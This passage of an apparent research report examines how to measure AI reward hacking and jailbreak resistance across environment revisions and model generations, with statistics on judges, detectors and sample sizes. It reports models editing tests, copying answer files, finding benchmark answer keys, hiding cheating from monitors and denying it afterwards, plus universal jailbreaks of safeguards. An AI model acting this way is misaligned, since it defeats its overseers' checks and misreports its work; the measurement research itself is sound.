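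The comparison covers one exploit, whereas a model in training can use any exploit that works. Attackers without the code may have missed this one partly because they were occupied with easier ones. If an attacker stops at its first success, the time it would have needed to find the second-easiest exploit remains unknown. Once a patch blocks the easiest exploit, the time needed to find any exploit may change, so evaluators who want to know how long the patch will hold need to measure that time again on the new revision.

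### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

No comparable series of search times seems to exist for training environments. The nearest parallel comes from tests of the safeguards that stop AI models from helping with dangerous requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to defeat these safeguards with universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply an attack that made the first system answer biological misuse requests, and more than seven hours to do the same with the second, about 40 times as long.

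The researchers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, so a yes-or-no measure would have shown no improvement. Search times do show a large improvement, but the comparison has only two data points, each from a different system, so it is weaker evidence about patching than repeated tests of one system would be.

The first search also used a public attack that the team already knew, as Davies (2025) explains in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work. The ten minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent discovering that attack, while the seven hours include developing a new one. This difference accounts for some of the 40-fold increase. Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric".

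The increase is also specific to a heavily defended kind of request. For one model, Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours across recent models from different developers. A developer who patched the most popular exploit in an environment and then timed only searches for that kind of exploit could similarly make the environment look harder to exploit than it is.

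The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. This is less than the seven hours for the second system in the earlier comparison, but it does not show that safeguards got weaker, because the system and the type of request were both different. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. A second timed search would have measured the effect of this patch directly, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

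### Keeping the attacker or the price constant

Search times fall when attackers improve, even if the environment doesn't change. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team also developed more sophisticated attacks. If the team improved between the two tests in the earlier comparison, the safeguards improved by more than the search times suggest. But the first test used a public attack, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

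AI attackers can improve much faster than people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded that trend. Task length is different from search speed, but if search speed grew at the same rate, the time needed to exploit an unchanged environment would fall to about a sixth in a year. Developers would need to make exploits about six times as hard to find to keep the measured time constant.

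One remedy is to keep the attacker fixed, including its tools and prompt, as in a row of the earlier grid, and to measure effort in tokens so that price cuts do not look like weaker defences. Human experts cannot be kept fixed, because they remember what worked last time. Instead, two groups of similar skill could attack the old and new revisions at the same time, with each group assigned to a revision at random.

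The other remedy is to standardise the cost of the search. The non-profit research organisation FAR.AI did this for safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques, ran it against four models under identical conditions, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58, or $24 for cyber requests alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reports the cost for each as more than $14,000. A lower bound is the right way to record an unfinished search, because it preserves the evidence that these two models are much harder to attack without claiming that no attack exists.

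A standard price still depends on the kind of attacker assumed. The FAR.AI figures assume one who makes little effort, and for some models an expert who could learn from successful attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also plans to update the leaderboard as attacks evolve. Adding newly published techniques to the toolkit could lower the price of jailbreaking a model even if its safeguards stayed the same, so comparing prices over time would require running the old toolkit alongside the new one.

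Researchers who run patching loops could collect similar data for training environments. Zeng and colleagues estimate that their full loop cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, but these totals combine attacking, patching and testing honest solutions. Reporting the cost of each successful attack separately would show whether exploits were becoming more expensive to find. Researchers could also run a frozen attacker on all 102 Terminal-Bench tasks across five revisions, with a budget of $10 per task per revision, for at most $5,100. That is close to the roughly $5,000 that Zhong and colleagues estimate they spent on model calls for all their hardening runs and evaluations.

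## Hacking rates from one model generation to the next

Most of the attackers described so far were told to look for exploits, but developers want to know how often models in training cheat when told to do the task. The hacking rate is the share of ordinary runs in which a model cheats. Running successive models on one unchanged revision of the environment fills in one column of the grid of revisions and generations.

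### Opportunity, ability and propensity

A model can reward hack only if the task has a working exploit (opportunity) and the model is able to find it (ability). It must also use the exploit without being asked to (propensity). The hacking rate is the product of the three:

hacking rate = opportunity × ability × propensity.

Opportunity is the share of tasks with a working exploit. Ability is the share of those tasks on which the model would find the exploit if it looked. Propensity is the share of these findable exploits that the model uses under ordinary instructions.

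Suppose patches reduce opportunity from 80 to 40 per cent, while a new model has twice its predecessor's ability (60 per cent, up from 30) and half its propensity (25 per cent, down from 50). The hacking rate halves, from 12 to 6 per cent. But each model, if told to cheat, would succeed on 24 per cent of the tasks in its own revision. The patches have only offset the new model's greater ability, so the whole decline comes from its lower propensity.

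The attack success rate roughly measures opportunity times ability, so dividing the hacking rate by it gives an estimate of propensity. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment that shows how much propensity can differ between models. The experiment uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. A separate secure verifier helps identify solutions that only the flawed one accepts. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

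When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5 per cent. GPT-OSS therefore used roughly 70 per cent of the exploits it could find, compared with less than 15 per cent for Qwen, even though the two had the same opportunity and about the same ability. These figures are rough, partly because asking a model to cheat may make it search harder than it otherwise would.

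Propensity also affects how quickly a model learns to reward hack in training. EleutherAI first tried to produce reward hacking by training smaller Qwen 3 models on the same kind of problems. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. A developer who trained only those models might have concluded that the environments had few exploitable flaws.

### Whether stronger models hack more

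Published comparisons differ on whether hacking rises with capability. One reason is that a stronger model can find more exploits but can also complete more tasks honestly, so it needs them less often.

In a hypothetical example, an older model solves 40 per cent of tasks honestly and hacks on 20 per cent of the rest, so it hacks on 12 per cent of all tasks. Its successor solves 80 per cent honestly and hacks on 40 per cent of the rest, or 8 per cent of all tasks. The overall hacking rate falls by a third, even though the new model is twice as likely to hack on a task it doesn't solve honestly. If the developer then switches to harder tasks, and the new model solves 40 per cent of them honestly and still hacks on 40 per cent of the rest, its overall rate rises to 24 per cent.

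Some benchmarks use tasks that a model cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) edits the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a check that conflicts with an existing one. The model is instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass must be a hack.

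On tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed by hacking 76 per cent of the time when one answer had been changed and 54 per cent when the checks conflicted. More capable models generally hacked more on these tasks, but the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hacked less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hacking rates also depended heavily on the type of task, and GPT-5's was only 2.9 per cent on short programming problems with one changed answer.

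The opposite trend appears where an honest solution exists and stronger models are more likely to reach it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as the written specification required. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

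Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden,

where each *s* is the share of tests passed. Almost every model did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so they had larger gaps.

This gap reflects ordinary programming failures as well as cheating. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. One agent wrote a "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, scoring 97 per cent on those and zero on the hidden ones. More often, an agent built each feature separately and failed to make them work together. One database program passed all the visible tests and 35 per cent of the hidden ones, which the researchers say was not deliberate reward hacking. A stronger model may therefore have a smaller gap simply because it is a better programmer.

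The trend is also fairly loose. Zhao and colleagues rank models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that measures programming skill only indirectly. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with all three search methods they compared. It also ran in different software from the OpenAI and open-weight models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

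The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides better evidence that difficulty matters. Kunvar Thaman tested 13 models on standard and hard variants of the same tasks. The hard variants had the same exploits but took more work to solve honestly, with successful honest runs using a median of 23 tool calls rather than 12. Every model hacked more on the hard variants. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2 per cent. An increase as small as Opus 4.5's could be chance, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be.

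Developers tend to give new models harder tasks, because a model learns little from tasks it always solves. A low hacking rate on last year's tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on the tasks that the next model will train on.

### Training as well as capability

Similarly capable models can hack at very different rates. On the standard tasks in Thaman's benchmark, Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time and o3 87.9 per cent, but Opus 4.5's hacking rate was zero and o3's was 11.8 per cent.

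Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after its initial training, hacked in 0.6 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9 per cent. R1-Zero's success rate was only 3.4 points higher, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the difference in hacking. However, all of the training after the base model differed between the two, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

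*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes four comparisons, each of an open model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In one pair, the later model had also received another form of training. The tests cover eight settings, only three of which involve coding. In one setting, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale. In another, a model that has to summarise several articles finds that one file is empty and can invent a summary.

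The hacking rate rose in all four model pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because the models' training had included many coding tasks. Most of the exploits take little skill, so the results mainly measure the models' propensity to hack. Ability also had some effect, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

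How much a model reasons before it acts can also affect the comparison. Six models all hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models among them hacked as much or more with no reasoning. A comparison between generations should therefore keep reasoning effort fixed, or a developer could mistake a change in the default effort for a change in the model.

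Capability is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the next generation's hacking rate. A change in training can raise or lower the rate by more than many of the patches described earlier did, so developers can't reliably use capability to estimate how many more patches each generation will need.

### One model, several rates

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew wide attention to reward hacking by new models with *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large suite of mostly software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

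METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. At the time, METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models but had not measured overall rates across models. Its 2025 figures are therefore a historical reference point for o3 and do not start a series across models.

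METR's 2026 results are also hard to place in a series. Rogero cites its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode. The previous Opus model had a rate of zero on the standard tasks in Thaman's benchmark. Most or all of the difference between the two rates could come from the tasks rather than the models. METR's figure also includes unsuccessful hacking attempts.

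In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested on them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts to cheat. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable.

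GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out in the same way when AISI tested five models on cyber tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text without exceeding set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if the rules banned it or it fell outside the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly below GPT-5.4's 14.1 per cent. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating.

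*Hack-Verifiable Environments* found similar variation under more uniform conditions. It compared models on 21 games with four kinds of planted exploit, and a model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Even exploits of the same kind produced widely different rates, partly because some were easier to discover.

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, used another definition in June 2026. According to Rogero, an auditing model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This is a share of successful runs, so it isn't comparable with a rate per run. If half the runs had succeeded, for example, the runs classified this way would have been about 32 per cent of all runs.

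Cursor also reported that more capable models generally hacked more, except among the GPT models. Cursor is a vendor with a commercial interest in how customers judge coding models, and its audit relied on a model's judgment. A replication by researchers without that interest would make the finding more convincing.

### Series from the same test

Tests that cover several models from one developer come closest to showing a change in hacking rates between generations. The table lists models roughly from older to newer. Each row uses a different test, so figures can be compared only within a row.

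| Test | OpenAI models | Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, standard tasks | GPT-4o 0.9%; o1 6.8%; o3-mini 7.1%; o3 11.8%; o4-mini 8.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.6%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.9%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.0%; Claude Opus 4.5 0.0% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, SWE-bench tasks with conflicting checks | o3 49%; GPT-5 54% | Claude Opus 4.1 50% |
| AISI cyber tasks, reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.4 14.1%; GPT-5.5 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%; Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% |

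The Claude models in the first row show the clearest rise and fall. All the models in that comparison ran in the same environments, so patches cannot explain the drop from 3.9 per cent to zero. The newer models also did slightly better on the tasks, so a loss of ability is an unlikely cause. They might have become less inclined to cheat, become better able to do the tasks honestly, or cheated in ways that Thaman's detection rules missed.

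Rates mostly rise across OpenAI's models in the same row, but Thaman arranges them by how much they rely on reinforcement learning, not as a history of one product line. The o-series models are reasoning models and GPT-4o is not, so the first step changes both the generation and the kind of training. Rates on AISI's cyber tasks are almost flat. GPT-5.5's rate was 2.7 points below GPT-5.4's, but with 475 runs per model, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, even if all the runs were independent.

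Developers could supply longer series in their system cards, the documents released with new models. Anthropic's May 2025 card includes hacking rates for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models in realistic coding environments. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the card gives few details of the tests, which Anthropic did not release. Outside researchers therefore cannot run these tests on other developers' models, and would struggle to check whether a lower rate in a later card came from the same tasks.

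### Hardening the environment for many models at once

Thaman's benchmark also has a hardened version. Hardening cut the average hacking rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, as mentioned earlier, and barely changed task success, which went from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Thaman reports these results only as averages across all models and tasks, so they do not fill in any individual cells of the grid. Separate results for each of the 13 models on both versions could have filled two whole columns.

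The missing breakdown matters because one model could still hack often despite the low average. If the 13 models had equal weight, an average of 0.8 per cent could mean that every model had that rate, or that one had a rate of 10.4 per cent and the other 12 never hacked. In the second case, hardening would have helped a developer training a model like the exception much less than the average suggests.

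The starting figure of 6.5 per cent also doesn't match the model-by-model results, where the 13 rates on standard tasks average 4.6 per cent. Thaman does not explain the difference. The hardening experiment may have included more of the difficult tasks, in which case even the column for the original environment would need new figures.

Thaman did separate the effects of four kinds of change, each of which he tried alone before combining them.

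| Version of the environment | Average hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files that the model can read | 4.1% |
| Stricter boundary around the grader | 3.8% |
| All four changes | 0.8% |

If each change removed the same proportion of hacking whether or not the others were present, all four together would leave about 1.3 per cent, somewhat more than the observed 0.8 per cent. Displacement could explain the difference, because a model that loses one exploit to a single change can switch to another, but it has fewer alternatives when all four changes are in place. If so, a patch tested alone may look less useful than it would be as part of a set.

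Patching one exploit did not always lead the model to another. In one run, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file containing the answers and copied them in two calls. With that file removed, the same agent did the search honestly. The patch worked well because the next easiest way to get the reward was to do the task.

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced hacking almost to zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and was particularly effective at reducing hacking by Claude Opus 4.1. On the tasks with conflicting checks, the Claude models did more than 79 per cent of their hacking by editing the tests, which a read-only file prevents. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, several of which still worked when the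 tests were read-only.

Another change let models stop and ask for human help when a task seemed faulty. This reduced GPT-5's hacking rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. The change that helps most therefore depends on the model. This is further evidence against the simple rule for the grid, which assigns each patch one fixed effect.

Adding tests can widen the gap between apparent and real success. Zhao and colleagues gave agents extra visible tests that combined several features. The gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on a compiler task. The researchers think the richer tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and can widen the gap when the agent has trouble making the parts work together at all.

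### What a falling rate could mean

A hacking rate that falls from one model generation to the next may mean that the environments have improved. If the new model still hacks on an old revision of the environments but not on the current one, the patches are probably responsible. If it hacks on neither, the cause is more likely to be the model, and there is no direct evidence that the patches had any effect.

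Training may have made the model more reluctant to cheat. Asking it to look for exploits, as EleutherAI did, would show whether it can still find them. Reluctance is valuable in itself, but the exploits remain, and models could use them again when the tasks become harder or when another model trains in the same environments.

Changing the prompt can lower the measured hacking rate even when the model stays the same. On short programming tasks with conflicting tests, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini reduced GPT-5's hacking rate from 92 to 1 per cent by using a different prompt. The most effective prompt told models to stop and report any faulty tests instead of trying to pass them. With the same prompt, o3's rate was still 33 per cent. A developer who adopted such wording between two generations could record a large drop in hacking without having patched any environments or done any further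 training.

Simply asking a model not to cheat may reduce hacking much less. METR tested several additions to the prompt on one RE-Bench task, running o3 20 times with each, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model planned to hack in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 70 per cent when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

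The rate can also fall because models hide their hacking better. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating discourages obvious cheating but also encourages cheating that the monitor misses. It cites OpenAI work in which models trained this way sometimes cheated in cleverer ways that were harder to detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring function, instead of penalising the model.

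The effect of concealment on a series of hacking rates depends on how hacking is detected. For models that reveal their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of hacking episodes, so a monitor that relied on these rationales would miss the other 28 per cent. If a later model hacked just as often but gave a rationale in only 36 per cent of its hacking episodes, the rate measured by the monitor would halve.

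Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated is no more reliable. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the models may have misunderstood the rules rather than tried to deceive. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because a model can pass them only by hacking, whatever it says afterwards. When another model judges the runs, its errors can also create a false trend in the measured hacking rate.

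Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. They treat this as a lower bound on how often models suspected it, because a model may suspect a test without saying so and most developers reveal at most part of a model's reasoning. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more likely to misbehave when researchers suppressed its tendency to remark that it was being tested.

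Recognising a test can also make a model more likely to hack it. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that its question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and then looked for the answer key online. It obtained the answers in two runs and failed in 16 others. Testing models in new environments with the same faults but unfamiliar tasks would help to show whether their hacking rates depend on recognising the test. A fair comparison between generations would require running the older models in the new environments too.

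## Measurement errors and sample sizes

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit rate depends on the evaluator's rule for which passing attempts count as exploits. If that rule changes between two measurements, the rate can rise or fall even if the environment and the model stay the same.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied several rules to the same attacks on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 received a description of a software bug, the tests and part of the reference fix, and was told to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. At least one submission passed on 14 of the tasks (28.6 per cent), and the first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported all 14 as hackable.

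Rajan later compared each passing submission with the reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only submissions that passed were the reference fix itself, in one case with a trivial rewording, so the attacker had done the task as intended. The table shows how the share changes under this rule and two stricter ones.

| A task is hackable if a passing submission ... | Tasks | Share |
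|---|---|---|
| passes the tests (no further check) | 14 | 28.6% |
| behaves differently from the reference fix on some input | 11 | 22.4% |
| looks like a genuine hack to a human reader | 8 | 16.3% |
| behaves differently on an input that the bug report describes | 4 | 8.2% |

None of these rules is clearly right. Code that differs from the reference on an unusual input may still be a valid fix, and a dozen inputs can miss a real difference. The rate also depends on the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, an average of 57.8 per cent of the tasks were hackable under the second rule.

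When Rajan withheld the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31 per cent of the model's passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix. Patches remove exploits but not legitimate solutions, so legitimate solutions make up a larger share of passing attacks as the patches improve. An evaluator who counts every pass as an exploit can therefore see the exploit rate settle above zero even if no exploits remain.

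The same ambiguity affects data from ordinary runs. Rajan examined 873 test-passing submissions that other researchers had used to train a coding model. Of these, 60.7 per cent behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 19.4 per cent did so on an input that the task described. Two reviewing models both labelled 6.4 per cent as wrong fixes, and at least one of them flagged 10.5 per cent.

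### Three counts of one audit

The conflicting counts of hackable tasks mentioned earlier appear to come from one audit of command-line tasks, described in three publications. In all three, the same models attacked tasks from five collections without seeing the verifiers, and 3,632 attacks succeeded. Bercovich and colleagues described the dataset in April 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported the audit in June, and Zeng and colleagues reported it again in October.

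| | April | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |
| Tasks examined | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hackable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| – from SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| – from the other collections | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (of 89) | 14 | 13 | 47 |

The collections overlap by 108 tasks, which explains why 1,968 entries correspond to 1,860 different tasks. The increase of 86 hackable tasks between June and October is much harder to explain, and all of it is outside SETA.

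Neither the two papers nor the dataset's description gives a reason. Several obvious explanations don't fit the published figures. Counting overlapping tasks twice would raise the April figure for the other collections only from 90 to 107. Including every task that the audit flagged provisionally, before a second round of attacks, would bring the total number of hackable tasks to 395, still short of 409.

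Another possible explanation is a looser definition of a hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that the dataset's folder of hacks contains both serious exploits and hacks that the judge considered non-serious, so the definition can be applied more or less strictly. But a looser definition should also have raised the number of successful attacks, which stayed at 3,632. Zeng and colleagues may have included more attacks without updating that total, though this is only a guess.

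Someone who treated the June and October figures as two measurements of Terminal-Bench 2.0 would conclude that its hackable share had risen from 15 to 53 per cent in four months. If the figures had come in the opposite order, patching would appear to have been very successful. This 38-point difference is larger than the effect of most real patches. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, 15 iterations of patching reduced the share of Terminal-Bench tasks that Opus 5 could exploit by about 30 points.

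### Errors by judges and detectors

Many studies use a model to decide whether a run contains an exploit, and its mistakes can make the exploit rate appear to fall or level off when it hasn't. Bercovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a detector on their dataset, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs. It caught 82 per cent of the hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but only 44 per cent when it could see just the commands and their output.

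Concealment can lower a measured hacking rate, as described earlier, and false alarms raise it. Suppose a model hacks in 10 per cent of its runs and reveals its reasoning. The detector flags 82 per cent of the hacking runs and 5 per cent of the others, so the measured hacking rate is 8.2 + 4.5 = 12.7 per cent. If the next model hacks equally often but hides its reasoning, the detector flags only 44 per cent of the hacking runs, and the measured rate falls to 4.4 + 4.5 = 8.9 per cent. A model that never hacked would still have a measured rate of 5 per cent.

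Evaluators can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates. If *m* is the measured rate, *t* the share of hacks that the detector catches and *e* the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, the true rate is

*r* = (*m* − *e*) / (*t* − *e*).

Both examples then give 10 per cent. However, *t* and *e* have to come from the model under test. With the reasoning removed, the detector was considerably worse at recognising Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks than GPT-5.4's.

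Honest runs wrongly flagged as hacks inflate the measured attack success rate most for attackers that often solve the task honestly even when told to cheat. In the same dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42 per cent of its attacks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2 per cent. A judge that misclassified one honest solution in 20 as a hack would add about two percentage points to Opus's measured attack success rate and almost nothing to Gemini's.

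Models also make mistakes when they judge whether a patch works. Rajan had one model write new tests to block known exploits on eight hackable tasks, and another judge whether the tests would succeed. The judge rated seven tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one task was repaired. Many of the new tests also rejected the reference fix, so they would have failed honest work.

An ordinary bug can have the same effect as a bad judge. One of Rajan's scripts inserted each exploit into the code before running the new tests. If part of the exploit didn't fit, the script dropped that part and ran the tests without reporting an error. A damaged exploit is likely to fail regardless of what the tests check, so a useless patch can appear to block it. Also replaying every exploit on the unpatched revision would catch this, because an intact exploit should still succeed there.

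Researchers can avoid judges by planting the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in a suite of 89 command-line tasks by including hidden solutions and tests that the model can read. The software automatically records each use of a planted exploit but doesn't detect any others. If a model switched from a planted exploit to an unplanted one, its recorded hacking rate would fall.

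### What a zero can rule out

Even with perfect detection, a success rate of zero leaves room for exploits that the test was too short to find. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a limit of 1 per cent after 300 failures and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

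The zeros that Zhong and colleagues report for KernelBench are good results, but they leave more room than they seem to. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49 unhinted attacks on the final revision succeeded, so the true success rate could be as high as 6 per cent. None of its 133 hinted attacks succeeded either, which gives a limit of 2.3 per cent for the mixture as a whole. But for any one of the 15 exploits there were only about nine attempts, and nine failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 28 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because 3/*n* is too rough for such a small sample.)

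The limit also applies only to the kind of search that found no exploits. Rajan had a coding agent attack the graders of 61 scientific tasks, with up to an hour for each, and it never succeeded. By the rule of three, at most about 5 per cent of such tasks should be open to this attacker. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, such as rescaling the numbers, and submitted them. Five of the 40 graders (12.5 per cent) accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had attacked four of those five graders without success.

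### Repeated attempts on the same tasks

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, as do most formulas for sample size. Several attempts on one task face the same verifier and tend to succeed or fail together, so they reveal less about environments in general than the same number of attempts on different tasks. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the choice of task makes no difference and 1 if all attempts on a task have the same outcome. With *m* attempts per task, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative is

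total attempts / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, for example, Opus 5 made 306 unhinted attempts to exploit the final Terminal-Bench revision, three per task, and 12.1 per cent succeeded. If 18 per cent of the tasks are exploitable and attempts on those succeed 66 per cent of the time, as estimated earlier, ρ is about 0.61 and the 306 attempts are worth about 137 independent ones. The 95 per cent margin of error on the success rate is then about 5.5 points, compared with 3.7 if the attempts were independent. Making 100 attempts per task instead of three would barely help, since all 10,200 would be worth only about 165 independent attempts.

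These margins apply to conclusions about similar tasks in general. If a conclusion is only about those 102 tasks, differences between tasks add no error, and extra attempts on each task are much more useful.

Chance can also make a task look repaired when nobody has changed it. Rajan ran Sonnet 5.5 on the 49 SWE-bench tasks three times with the same prompt, and it exploited 28, 29 and 28 of them. The totals were very stable, but the exploited tasks varied. It exploited 35 tasks in at least one run and 29 in at least two, which implies that it exploited only 21 in all three. On average, about a sixth of the tasks it exploited in one run were not exploited in another. If a developer applied patches that had no effect to the 28 tasks from the first run and tested them again, four or five would probably appear fixed. Retesting unpatched tasks at the same time would show how much of the apparent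 improvement was due to chance.

### How many attempts a late decline requires

Early patches often produce large falls that a small test can detect. Later changes are smaller, and the number of attempts needed rises with the inverse square of the difference. To distinguish success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each revision needs about

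*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent attempts. The 80 per cent chance is the test's power. The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and power.

In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the success rate of Opus 5's unhinted attacks fell from 13.1 per cent at iteration 5 to 12.1 per cent at iteration 15. The expression in square brackets is 0.220 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so *n* is about 17,300, whereas Zeng and colleagues ran 306 attempts per revision. The table gives the same calculation for other parts of their data.

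| Attack | Iterations | Success rate | Independent attempts needed per revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted | 0 to 5 | 30.1% to 13.1% | 90 |
| Unhinted | 5 to 15 | 13.1% to 12.1% | 17,300 |
| Verifier-aware | 5 to 15 | 72.9% to 63.1% | 350 |
| Verifier-aware | 10 to 15 | 67.0% to 63.1% | 2,300 |

A sample of 306 is more than enough to detect the early fall and almost enough to detect the later fall in verifier-aware attacks, but it is far too small to detect a small change at the end of the unhinted curve. If the true rate fell by one point there, a test of this size would detect it only about 7 per cent of the time, little better than the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The rate would have to drop from 13.1 to about 6.4 per cent for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The flat part of the curve is therefore compatible with a floor, a continuing slow decline or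 a slight rise.

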